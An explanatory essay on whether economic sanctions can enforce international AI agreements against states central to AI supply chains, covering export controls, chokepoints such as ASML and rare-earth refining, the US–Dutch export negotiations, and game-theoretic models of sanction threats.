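# Sanctioning a state at the center of AI supply chains

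## Sanctions, AI agreements and who makes what in the AI supply chain

An economic sanction is a restriction on trade, finance or technology that one state or group of states places on another to punish its conduct or change it. The state or group that imposes or threatens the restriction is the sender, and the other state is the target. In February 2022, less than a day after Russian troops crossed into Ukraine, the United States (the sender) announced controls on goods bound for Russia and Belarus (the targets), including many that foreign firms make with American technology, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*. Writers on AI governance often propose sanctions as the penalty for breaking an international agreement on AI, because a diplomatic protest does a violator little harm and an attack on its data centers could start a war.

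The target of a sanction can respond with a counter-sanction, an economic penalty of its own, which hurts most when the target sells something the sender needs. On April 2, 2025, President Trump announced an extra 34% tariff on Chinese goods. Two days later, China matched the tariff and began to require export licenses for seven rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons (Natalucci and Rebucci, *Chips & tokens at the fault lines*, 2026). Most of the tariffs have since come down. But after a summit in September 2026, the White House was still trying to get rare earth shipments back to "appropriate levels", according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

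### Export controls and the foreign direct product rule

An export control forbids selling a good abroad or requires the seller to get a government license first. American limits on AI chips are a clear example. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes the H200, a second-tier processor from the American firm Nvidia, as the most advanced chip China can buy under license.

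An export control is a sanction only when it punishes a particular act. The limit on chips for China is a standing policy that Washington would keep however well China behaved on AI safety, whereas the Russian measure used the same legal machinery as a penalty. A standing control leaves Washington with less to threaten later. If China broke an AI agreement tomorrow, the only Nvidia chips left to withhold would be the H200 and weaker models, and Bessent speaks of a "paucity of orders" for the H200 while China builds up its own chip industry.

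The foreign direct product rule extends US export license requirements beyond goods that leave the United States to goods that foreign firms make abroad using certain US technology or software. The original version dates from May 1959, according to Akin Gump's *US government clarifies, reorganizes and renames descriptions*, and there are now several versions for different goods and buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the rule.

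The regulation, as BIS publishes it, applies US export law to a good that meets two tests, even if the good has never been in the United States. A good meets the first test if it is the "direct product" of listed US technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is itself a direct product of such technology. The second test concerns where the good is going or who will use it. If a good meets both, the seller must then work out whether that particular sale needs a license, since some sales do not.

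Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI processor and orders it from a factory in Taiwan. No American firm is a party to the deal, but the factory relies on machines based on US technology. If the chip is powerful enough to fall under the advanced-computing version of the US foreign-direct product rule, the Taiwanese manufacturer needs the US government's permission to ship it to China. An older text of the rule, BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, applied that version only to chips and technology with a link to China or Macau. It has since come to cover destinations worldwide, and BIS kept that scope in a new rule of November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

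The version for chipmaking equipment reaches further still. If the buyer is a certain kind of listed company, or a plant in China that makes advanced chips, a foreign-made machine can fall under US law because it contains a chip from a factory that uses US technology, though there are exclusions. The rule has force because of the American position in the industry. Natalucci and Rebucci point out that every modern chip depends at some stage on US design software or US manufacturing tools. Foreign firms would have little reason to obey the same law if it came from a state without that position.

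The November 2026 rule also extends the controls from chips to their remote use. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop buyers from getting around the restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to any data center that they know will provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is equivalent to somewhat under 800 of Nvidia's H100 processors, a small installation by current standards.

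### What states have promised about AI

Governments made several international commitments on AI in the autumn of 2026, none of which carries an economic penalty. The broadest in content is the Paris Call of November 9. Its signers promise a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and faster sharing of information about serious incidents, and the developers among them promise mechanisms to shut down their own models. The full text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), allows for "clear incentives" to put safety first but names no consequence for a signer that breaks its commitments. It lists nine governments, including France, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, while Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six governments and ten companies. Neither count includes the United States, China, Google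 or Meta, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks means of enforcement.

On September 21, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Separately, Washington and Beijing agreed in September on a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The accounts of the two meetings do not describe what would happen if one side ignored the understanding.

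Another accord concerns AI supply chains but does not regulate AI development. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times, describes a nine-government effort in November to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China. The effort suggests that governments already see these networks as a source of pressure.

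Sanctions for violations would therefore require a stricter agreement than any of these, and some proposed treaties do include penalties. The most commonly proposed rule is a limit on the computation used in a training run, the process in which a developer feeds data through thousands of processors, often for months, to produce a model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how governments might check compliance with such a limit. They assume that the violator is a state with ample resources. Large runs normally take place in a few big data centers, but a state hiding one would probably spread it over many smaller sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, and link them to work as one. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory onward to searching for secret data centers.

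A state could also violate the agreement by moving chips out of a declared site, keeping inspectors away, or submitting a less dangerous model for evaluation than the one it uses. Scher and Thiergart judge verification feasible given enough political will, though most of the methods they describe need years of development. They leave enforcement aside, but it depends partly on verification. A sender that suspects a hidden training run may have only partial evidence, which is a weak basis for asking allies to give up trade with a major supplier.

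### The supply chain, stage by stage

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, depends on a long chain of suppliers, and two or three firms dominate many of the stages. Natalucci and Rebucci attribute this to cost. As chips became harder to make and factories more expensive, the industry split into specialists. Companies such as Nvidia design chips but own no factories, while other companies manufacture, assemble and test them. A stage with few suppliers and no ready substitute is a chokepoint.

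The first stage is design software. A modern processor has billions of components, too many to lay out by hand, and two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, have a near-duopoly on the programs that do it. Chip design is also largely American. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Nvidia's processors supply over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, Google and Amazon provide much of the rest, and the Chinese firm Huawei provides a small but growing share.

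Lithography prints the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and one Dutch company, ASML, has a near-monopoly on the machines that produce it. ASML relies on two German suppliers, Zeiss for the optics and Trumpf for the lasers. Japanese firms lead in related fields, with Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO in materials and Tokyo Electron in equipment for processing wafers. American and allied pressure on China has the most effect in chip design software and extreme ultraviolet machines. Analysts cited by Natalucci and Rebucci estimate that China is 5 to 10 years away from making its own version of either.

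The next stage is fabrication, the manufacture of the chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, so no other state can currently take Taiwan's place in the chain. China's factories are strong in older generations of chips, which are not used to train frontier models but are used in cars, appliances and industrial equipment. The shortages of the Covid years showed how much other countries depend on a steady supply of these older chips. Two South Korean firms, Samsung and SK Hynix, dominate the production of memory chips, which hold data while a processor works on it.

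Packaging turns a processed wafer into finished chips, and China is one of the largest hubs for this work. Packaging is less technically demanding than fabrication, but Natalucci and Rebucci think it would be hard to move much of it out of China soon. They are describing chips of all kinds, so their account does not show that AI processors in particular are packaged in China.

China's position is strongest in mineral processing. It has more than 60% of the world's rare-earth mining and 90% of its processing capacity, and it dominates the supply of gallium and germanium, two other metals important in electronics. Its share of processing matters more than its share of mining because ore from an Australian or American mine is of little use until it is refined, usually in China. Natalucci and Rebucci estimate that other countries need at least five years to build enough refining capacity of their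 own. They add that cutting off supply would not directly affect the firms at the core of the American lead in technology. It would affect arms makers and manufacturing at large, so the damage to AI itself would be mostly indirect.

Data centers are at the end of the AI supply chain. The United States has 5,427 of them, more than ten times as many as any other country, but many have nothing to do with AI, so computing power is a better measure. As of May 2025, Epoch AI, a research group, put about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in the United States and 15% in China. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's later data on chip ownership and puts China's share at about 11%, measured by electric power. Because one figure measures performance and the other measures power, the difference does not prove that China's share fell. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google,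 Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

Frontier models come closer than any of their inputs to being made in just two countries. A chart by Poleg, built on Epoch's database of notable models up to August 2026, attributes nearly all the estimated training computation to the United States and China. The database is selective, but JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) similarly describes "fundamentally a two-country race", with the United States ahead in models and computing power.

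| Stage | Leading state and firms | Strength of position |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | United States: Synopsys, Cadence | Near-duopoly |
| Chip design | United States: Nvidia, Google, Amazon | Nvidia alone over 60% of AI computing capacity |
| Lithography | Netherlands: ASML | Near-monopoly on extreme ultraviolet machines |
| Fabrication | Taiwan: TSMC | Almost every leading AI chip |
| Memory | South Korea: Samsung, SK Hynix | Dominant |
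| Packaging | China, among others | One of the largest hubs for chips in general |
| Mineral processing | China | 90% of rare-earth processing |
| Data centers | United States: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | About three-quarters of AI cluster performance (May 2025) |
| Frontier models | United States, then China | Together nearly all training computation |

Only the United States and China could currently carry out a large forbidden training run, because only they have the necessary chips, data centers and developers in one place. They are also among the hardest suppliers to replace. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea control stages of the supply chain just as firmly, but they train few frontier models, and a coalition would want their help imposing sanctions long before it had reason to sanction them. A state that merely buys chips or rents out data center space would be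 easy to punish, but is unlikely to commit the violation that worries people most. Can the threat of sanctions restrain a state whose goods the sanctioning states need, and for how long?

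## What makes a state central: chokepoints and the leverage they give

A state facing sanctions can threaten to stop selling what the states imposing the sanctions need, but the threat has force only if those states would struggle to find the goods elsewhere. Many dominant suppliers lack this leverage because their customers could replace them quickly. In Diggle and Bartholomew's *How are the US and China weaponising the global economy?* (2025), Edward Fishman, a former sanctions official at the US State Department, compares clothing with rare earths. If a country with 90% of the world's clothing industry stopped selling to the United States, Americans could start making their own T-shirts within a few months, but replacing China's similar share of rare-earth refining would take many years.

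### What counts as a chokepoint

Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* sets two tests for a chokepoint besides a lack of ready substitutes. New suppliers must face high barriers to entry, and engineers must have no easy way to design around the product.

ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which have no competitor, pass all three. A rival would have to reproduce a light source that has more than 450,000 components and fires a laser at droplets of tin 50,000 times a second. The best-known alternative is to stamp the circuit onto the wafer instead of printing it with light. Canon has worked on this for years, but nobody has found a way to keep such fine stamps from wearing down.

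A large economy has a different kind of power because it can close its market to foreign sellers. Taiwan's market is too small for that to matter much. Yet Taiwan has considerable power over many countries because it dominates semiconductors, according to Liu and Yang (2025) in *International Power*.

An input can be important without being a chokepoint. A data center can't run without electricity, but electricity gives foreign states no leverage over one that runs on local power. *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026) therefore rates a technology separately for exposure (how far a country depends on it and how hard it would be to replace) and for strategic importance. It advises governments to leave the market alone where exposure is high and importance is low.

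A state is central if it controls an AI input that others cannot replace within the time that matters, which depends on the dispute. For example, a forbidden training run might last a few months, so for a coalition that wants to stop one, an input that takes five years to replace is effectively irreplaceable.

### How networks produce hubs

The best-known theory of this kind of power is Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that businesses create the hubs, usually for ordinary commercial reasons, and governments later discover how they can use them. Newcomers to a network tend to connect to the members that already have the most connections. Many services become more useful as more people use them, and firms in the middle learn more than firms at the edge. Over the years, these effects concentrate most of the traffic in a few places.

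SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments, grew this way. In the 1970s, the New York bank that later became Citibank was developing its own messaging system. Its American competitors and a group of European banks did not want to depend on that system, so they set up SWIFT as a cooperative near Brussels. In 1977, about 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT. By 2016, it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank that left would have had trouble doing business abroad.

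A government can use a hub to collect the information that passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose guards can see every inmate. The government can also shut an adversary out of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require legal or physical authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can use that authority. The United States, for example, can make internet companies hand over data but has no domestic institutions that can order them to cut other countries off. In financial messaging, it can do both if its European allies agree.

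AI hardware offers opportunities of both kinds. In July 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's executives that one of their EUV machines might have reached China. According to *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026), the company replied that it had never shipped one there and could account for every installed machine through remote telemetry. A government with access to such records would know a good deal about who can make advanced chips. The foreign direct product rule gives Washington the legal means to cut buyers off.

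Farrell and Newman argue against an older view, which they associate with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, that dependence usually runs in both directions and that imbalances shrink as competitors fill the gaps. They accept that networks can change in the long run but think hubs reinforce themselves over the short and medium term. Their evidence comes from finance and the internet, where each new user makes the network more valuable to the others. In chipmaking, the main obstacle to replacing a hub is cost. A state willing to lose money for a decade can overcome that obstacle more easily than it can persuade 11,000 banks to switch systems together, so the theory may overstate how durable hardware chokepoints are.

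### Why the last few percent matter

Economists have tried to measure this power. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, define it as the ability to get a foreign government or firm to do something it would otherwise refuse. Suppose a powerful state demands a concession and threatens to withhold an input. The other side will refuse if conceding would leave it worse off than doing without the input. The most the powerful state can extract is therefore the difference between how well off the other side is with the input and without it. Better alternatives shrink that difference. Clayton et al. note that the threat to keep ASML's machines from China is powerful only as long as China cannot buy or build close substitutes.

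Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, give a formula for the damage. Let ω be the share of a country's imports of some input that a foreign power controls, and let θ be the trade elasticity, which measures how easily buyers switch suppliers. If the foreign power cuts off its share, the effective cost of the imported input is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − ω))^(1/θ)

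The table applies the formula to a metal that a country buys entirely from abroad, for buyers who find it hard to switch (θ = 1) and for buyers who find it fairly easy (θ = 5).

| Share of imports cut off | Cost multiplied by, if switching is hard (θ = 1) | Cost multiplied by, if switching is easy (θ = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.15 |
| 75% | 4 | 1.32 |
| 85% | 6.7 | 1.46 |
| 95% | 20 | 1.82 |
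| 99% | 100 | 2.51 |

Where switching is hard, going from 50% control to 85% raises the multiplier by 4.7, and going from 85% to 95% raises it by another 13.3, almost three times as much. Even where switching is easy, the last ten percentage points of control add slightly more damage than the previous 35.

This helps the buyer, because a new mine and refinery that take the dominant supplier's share from 95% down to 85% cut the multiplier by two-thirds. The newcomer gains very little power, since withdrawing a 10% share would raise the cost by only 11%. Clayton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to finance, where the United States and its allies often control more than 80 or 90% of a country's foreign supply. A Chinese alternative with only a tenth of the market would let many small and medium-sized economies withstand much of the pressure.

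Clayton and colleagues use an elasticity of 5 for goods in general and a little under 0.8 for financial services, and they warn that broad categories of goods can hide narrow dependencies such as rare earths. They also assume that the buyer is too small for its extra orders to raise prices elsewhere. If a whole coalition lost its main supplier at once, its members would bid against each other for the remaining supply, raising the cost above the table's figures. A twentyfold increase in a trivial expense may still be bearable, depending on whether production can continue with less of the input or with none. Leading-edge chipmaking cannot continue without lithography, even if the machines account for only a small part of the final price.

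Liu and Yang also let the threatened state retaliate, and measure one state's power over another as the difference between their dependence on each other. They divide each state's import shares by the goods' trade elasticity, so that goods that are hard to replace count for more. Suppose A gets 10% of its imports from B, all of it chips with an elasticity of 1, while B gets 30% of its imports from A, all of it furniture with an elasticity of 5. A's dependence is 0.10 and B's is 0.06. B has more power, even though it gets three times as large a share of its imports from A as A gets from B.

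Liu and Yang then compared this measure with 19 million diplomatic events recorded between 2001 and 2021, ranging from negotiation offers to military threats. When the imbalance between two states grew by one standard deviation, their dealings with each other increased by about 38% on average in the following year. The effect was stronger for goods that are hard to replace, as the theory predicts. This evidence suggests that trade power leads governments to engage with each other more, but it doesn't show whether the stronger state gets its way, because Liu and Yang could not observe what would have happened without those dealings.

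### The Netherlands, the United States and ASML

By these theories, the Netherlands should be powerful. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) write that ASML gives Europe "great leverage", and Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats the company as a Dutch bargaining chip. Dylan, who previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested the idea by interviewing former senior officials from both governments about their negotiations over exports to China.

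EUV machines had been off limits to China since 2019. In the negotiations, the Americans wanted to restrict an older type as well, deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which use light of a longer wavelength and can make chips down to the 7-nanometer generation. ASML dominates this market too, though Nikon competes with it.

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of eleven types of American chipmaking equipment without waiting for its allies. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* calls this a gamble, because Dutch and Japanese firms could have filled the gap in the Chinese market. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said in November that Washington could not simply impose its wishes, "because the Americans need us too". President Biden raised the matter with Prime Minister Mark Rutte at the White House in January 2023,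 and the two governments reached an unpublished deal later that month. In June the Netherlands imposed license requirements on ASML's most precise immersion machines.

Sales to China then rose. In September 2023 the Dutch government issued licenses that let ASML keep shipping until January, and the company reportedly sent 21 DUV machines to China in October and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's immersion sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023. US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo raised the issue with ASML chief executive Peter Wennink, and in January 2024 the Dutch government revoked licenses for two of the advanced models.

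Washington also acted on its own authority. In October 2023 it claimed jurisdiction over some less precise ASML machines bound for advanced chip plants, regardless of how much American content they contained. That claim ended when the Dutch adopted matching controls in September 2024. In December 2024 the United States used the foreign direct product rule to control ASML machines re-exported from third countries.

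The interviews suggest that the Dutch were acting under American pressure rather than using leverage of their own. One former US official said they acted "because the United States was forcing them to". Some of the evidence still looks like Dutch leverage. The American controls of October 2022 hurt American equipment makers and answered a Dutch complaint that American tools were helping China make up for its lack of EUV machines. Alan Estevez, a senior Commerce official, publicly called them a "down payment". The Dutch also gained several months in which ASML could go on selling. But the two governments had agreed the timetable for the Dutch controls in advance, and the Americans would not have imposed their own controls unless they expected them to slow Chinese chipmaking.

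Several Americans regretted not pushing harder. One described the foreign direct product rule as a "pistol on the table" throughout the talks. When Dylan asked why they had not used it sooner, they mainly cited the Biden administration's commitment to its alliances, though some mentioned a fear that foreign firms would design American parts out of their products. No former US official cited the risk of Dutch retaliation as a reason.

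The Dutch could have retaliated by withholding EUV machines from chipmakers that the United States relies on. But ASML makes those machines under a license from the US Department of Energy, gets their light source from its subsidiary in San Diego, and depends on chips designed with American software. Europe also accounted for less than 1% of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to Casteels. A Dutch embargo would have cut ASML off from its customers and then, quite possibly, from its parts suppliers.

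Washington could also have retaliated in finance or defense. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) identifies this ability to combine threats from unrelated economic relationships as the source of a dominant state's power. Washington could also press the company directly, as Raimondo did. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) notes that one advantage of coercing firms is that a firm gives less weight than its government to the wider consequences of giving in.

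This single case is limited evidence. Dylan gives no count of the interviews, and former American officials may prefer to remember restraint as loyalty to allies. Some interviewees recalled ASML and the Dutch government negotiating jointly with the Americans, which conflicts with Wennink's statement at the time that the company had no representatives at the talks (Fortune 2023). More importantly, the Dutch never threatened to withhold EUV machines, so nobody knows how Washington would have reacted. The Netherlands is also an American ally that had little desire for confrontation, so it is a poor guide to how a rival such as China would behave. Still, ASML is about as strong a chokepoint as a middle power could have. If American officials did not worry about losing access to it, other middle powers should not expect their weaker positions to work as a deterrent.

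Events since 2024 mostly support this reading. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to align their controls with American ones before the United States extended its own rules to nearly everything ASML builds. Casteels reports that the Dutch sent a trade delegation to lobby against it. The Dutch have kept some independence, though. ASML was still selling equipment to Chinese customers and servicing their machines in the spring of 2026, which CNAS's *Dutch Export Controls Don't Go Far Enough on China* (2026) criticizes. Washington evidently places some value on Dutch consent, but it is still willing to threaten to act without it.

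### Three conditions for leverage

From this case Dylan draws three conditions that a middle power must meet to have real leverage over a leading one:

- It controls a chokepoint that the leading power cannot easily replace.
- Losing access would cost the leading power more than it costs the middle power.
- It can withstand escalation, at least for the period that matters, whether in the same supply chain or in other fields such as finance and security.

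The economists' models give reasons for each of these conditions. A supplier loses leverage quickly once buyers have an alternative, the balance of dependence matters because the target can retaliate, and a dominant state can bring in threats from elsewhere. The condition about relative cost is probably too strict, because a government that cares more about a dispute may accept the heavier loss. Even so, the conditions are a useful first test of any potential target, including the two leading powers.

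China meets all three conditions with refined rare earths, at least for now. Its 2025 export controls shut factories within weeks and pushed Washington into a truce, as Fishman recounts in Goldman Sachs' *Edward Fishman on Economic Chokepoints* (2026). The United States meets the conditions against almost every other state because it can combine the dollar system with its hold on chip design and software, but the truce casts doubt on whether it could outlast China. Taiwan makes chips that no one else can replace, but an embargo would cut off its leading company's income, and the danger from China leaves it poorly able to withstand escalation. The Netherlands has an equally irreplaceable chipmaking machine, but in a confrontation with the United States it would probably suffer more harm than it inflicted and give way first.

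## When a threat of sanctions is believed

A coalition that could badly hurt China or the United States might still not dare to, because either one could hurt it back. A skeptic can turn this into an argument that threatening a central state is pointless:

1. A threat of sanctions deters a violation only if the target believes it.
2. The target believes it only if carrying it out would suit the sender once the target had defied it.
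3. Against a central state, it usually would not suit the sender.
4. So threats against central states usually fail.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must dispute at least one of them. A simple game shows which premises are open to question.

### The game, solved backwards

*The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) describes a sequence of moves shared by most theories of economic coercion. The sender threatens sanctions unless the target meets a demand. If the target refuses, the sender either imposes the sanctions or backs down. Game theorists start from the sender's final decision and work backwards, because the target's choice depends on what it expects the sender to do.

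Let V be the value to the sender of ending the violation, and p the chance that sanctions would end it. Let C be the cost of imposing them, including any retaliation. A sender that backs down also loses some of its reputation for carrying out threats, and R is what that reputation is worth. The sender imposes sanctions if

pV + R > C

One move earlier, the target has to guess whether this condition holds. Let q be the probability it gives to sanctions, H the harm they would do, and G its gain from the violation. The target complies if

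qH > G

The table shows two invented cases, with amounts in billions of dollars. One target is a peripheral state that rents out data center space. The other is a central state that refines metals the sender cannot get elsewhere.

| | Peripheral target | Central target |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the sender of ending the violation (V) | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that sanctions end it (p) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Value of a kept reputation (R) | 10 | 10 |
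| Sender's benefit from imposing (pV + R) | 60 | 30 |
| Sender's cost (C) | 5 | 80 |
| Sender's choice if defied | Impose | Back down |
| Harm to the target (H) | 60 | 150 |
| Target's gain from the violation (G) | 20 | 50 |
| Target's choice | Comply | Defy |

In both cases, sanctions would cost the target three times what it gains from the violation. The peripheral state complies because it expects the sender to impose them, while the central state defies the threat because it knows the sender would lose 50 by doing so. To make the threat against the central state believable, the sender would have to get its costs below 30 or care three and a half times as much about the violation.

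### How sure the target has to be

In the table, each government knows the other's numbers, but real governments have to guess, which weakens the second premise. The central target would gain 50 from the violation and lose 150 if sanctioned, so it should comply whenever it sees more than a one-in-three chance of sanctions. Suppose it thinks there is a 40% chance that the sender values ending the violation at 400, enough to make sanctions worthwhile. Its expected loss from sanctions is then 60, more than the 50 it would gain, so it complies even though the sender would probably have backed down.

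The more sanctions would hurt a state, the less likely they need to be for the threat to deter it. A central state that depends heavily on the sender's goods, as China and the United States depend on each other's, may find even a modest risk of sanctions too high.

The premise also assumes that a government and its country have the same interests. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) reviews a large literature on leaders who impose sanctions they expect to fail, because voters want them to do something and the losses from military action would be too great. *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power* (Mertens) cites evidence that American presidents gain public support when they impose sanctions. A target that knows about these political incentives may fear sanctions that make no economic sense for the sender. But domestic politics can also stop a government from carrying out a threat, as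 it did in Washington in the 1990s.

### What a record of empty threats costs

For years the United States threatened to end China's normal tariff treatment, then called most-favored-nation status, unless Beijing improved its human rights record. *Reputations in Economic Coercion* (Kleinberg 2008) describes how the threat lost credibility. The status came up for renewal every year, and the debates in Congress grew heated after the killing of protesters at Tiananmen Square in 1989. Human rights groups, anti-communists and protectionists wanted to use the status as leverage, but exporters did not, and a business council estimated that ending it could eliminate 100,000 American jobs. China refused to yield, and the United States renewed the status each time. In May 1994 President Clinton committed to renewing it without conditions, and China received permanent normal status in 2000.

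Kleinberg argues that targets are more likely to believe a sender that has carried out its past threats than one that has backed down. She tested this on a database of sanctions threats and found that a record of following through made later threats more effective.

This makes an empty threat worse than no threat. If the sender in the table threatened the central state and backed down, the peripheral state might lower its estimate of the risk of sanctions. If that estimate fell below one in three, the peripheral state would defy the sender too, and the sender would have to impose sanctions where a threat alone had been enough.

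It is less clear how far a reputation carries from one dispute to another. Washington never withdrew China's tariff status, yet in 2022 it restricted chip and equipment sales to China at some cost to American firms. A Chinese official trying to guess how Washington would respond to a breach of an AI agreement would probably learn more from the chip controls than from the tariff debates.

### Threats that leave no sanctions to observe

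In his 2003 article, Drezner argues that the low published success rates for sanctions miss most of the threats that worked. A target that would rather concede than bear sanctions has good reason to concede before they start, which leaves no sanctions to count. The survey that most scholars use, by Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott, found a success rate of 34% between 1900 and 1990. Robert Pape re-examined the same cases and accepted only 5% as successes. Only five of the survey's 116 cases ended at the threat stage, and Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott rated four of those five as complete successes.

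Governments often keep threats of sanctions secret, so Drezner studied 195 cases involving trade barriers, labor standards and environmental rules, where American officials have to make such threats formally. The contrast between threatening and imposing sanctions was clearest in the environmental disputes, where targets made significant concessions in 35 of the 38 cases that ended with a threat, but in only 20 of the 38 in which sanctions followed.

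*Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi, 2021) used a broader sample of 625 threats that governments around the world made between 1945 and 2005. The percentages below are calculated from the counts in the two studies.

| | Drezner: 195 American threats | Morgan and Kobayashi: 625 threats worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Target conceded before sanctions, as a share of all threats | 46% | 21% |
| Sender imposed sanctions, as a share of threats that failed | 57% | 58% |
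| Target conceded after sanctions, as a share of sanctions imposed | 42% | 33% |
| Share of all successes that came before sanctions | 78% | 59% |

Drezner reports a higher success rate for threats, 67%, because he leaves out the ones that failed and led to sanctions. The same calculation gives 39% for the larger sample, and by this measure threats did better than imposed sanctions in both samples. When all threats are counted, though, the advantage nearly disappears in Drezner's sample and reverses in the larger one. So it is doubtful that threats work better than sanctions. It is much clearer that most successes happen before any sanctions begin, so a list of imposed sanctions omits them.

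The third row also qualifies the first premise, because some targets that did not concede when threatened did so once sanctions began. A sender can therefore still win concessions by imposing sanctions, even if nobody believed its threat.

When a threat failed, senders imposed the sanctions somewhat more than half the time. A target that thought its opponent typical would therefore expect sanctions, but a central state has good reason to think its own case is different. Senders that expect to back down often make no threat, which leaves no record of their cases. Drezner concedes that this bias is possible, and it is probably worst for central states, because the likely cost of sanctioning them can stop a government from making a threat.

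An AI agreement with penalties in its text would make this sorting happen even earlier, because states would know about the sanctions before deciding whether to cheat. Aakre (2006), in *When Do (Explicit) Threats Of Sanctions Work?*, reasons that we should expect violations only from states prepared to suffer the consequences. The agreement's successes would be the states that never broke it. The violators a coalition faced would mostly be governments that thought it was bluffing or could bear the sanctions, and a new threat would have little effect on those that could bear the sanctions.

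### Do governments really reason this way?

Morgan and Kobayashi also used their data to test a more elaborate game, in which the sender does not know what sort of target it faces. A weak target would give in soon after sanctions began, while a tough one would hold out indefinitely. A sender that never imposed sanctions would get nothing from either, so it has to impose them some of the time. In the game's solution it does so with probability

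G / (G + h)

where h is the harm from a short spell of sanctions. If G is 50 and h is 150, the sender needs to impose sanctions only a quarter of the time to leave a weak target indifferent between conceding and holding out. The figure is lower than the earlier one in three because this target loses its gain once it gives in.

The formula implies, oddly, that senders should impose sanctions less often when the sanctions would hurt the target more. A target that holds out against a severe threat is probably tough, so carrying out the threat would achieve little. In the data, senders imposed sanctions more often when the threat was severe. Threats did succeed less often when sanctions would be costly to the sender, as the skeptic would expect, but that result lost statistical significance once Morgan and Kobayashi controlled for other factors. They conclude that governments pay little attention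 to each other, at least in the way bargaining theory assumes.

They suggest that the theory is wrong about the costs. Sanctions are laws that firms have to obey, evade or work around. Once firms have found other customers and suppliers, most of the damage has been done, and a government that concedes at that point recovers little. So p would fall quickly over time.

Losing a chokepoint may be different from most of the cases Morgan and Kobayashi studied. Finding another source of leading-edge chips or refined rare earths takes years, so the pressure on both the sender and the target would last longer. The game still helps work out what a careful government should do, but it is weaker evidence of what governments will do. This limitation applies to the skeptic's argument as much as to replies to it.

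### Why rivals sanction each other and win little

The United States and China expect to be in dispute for a long time, which affects both the state threatening sanctions and its target. In his 1999 book, Drezner calls the result the sanctions paradox. Rivals sanction each other more often than allies do but win fewer concessions.

His explanation is based on conflict expectations, meaning how much two states expect future disputes with each other. A sender that expects many more disputes cares about its reputation and denying its opponent any advantage, so it will accept costly sanctions. The target has the same worries. A concession now would weaken it in the next dispute, so it holds out even when conceding would do it less harm today. Allies expect fewer disputes and give more weight to the immediate costs. But a sender will threaten an ally only if sanctions would hurt the ally a lot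 and the sender very little.

In the game, rivalry raises both R for the sender and the target's cost of complying. For the central target, if R rose from 10 to 70, the sender would impose sanctions because its benefit of 90 would exceed its cost of 80. But if the target's cost of complying rose from 50 to 160, the target would defy sanctions even if it were certain they would come.

In one of Drezner's cases, Israel wanted American guarantees for $10 billion in loans in 1991. The first Bush administration, which was trying to arrange a Middle East peace conference, delayed the guarantees and then refused them unless Israel stopped building new settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir accepted the delay but would not stop building. By Drezner's account, officials in both countries agree that this is why Shamir lost the election of June 1992. In August his successor,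 Yitzhak Rabin, agreed to freeze new settlements in return for the guarantees.

Drezner contrasts this with the United Nations sanctions on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The sanctions cost Iraq about half of its prewar national product, but it still refused to give up any Kuwaiti territory.

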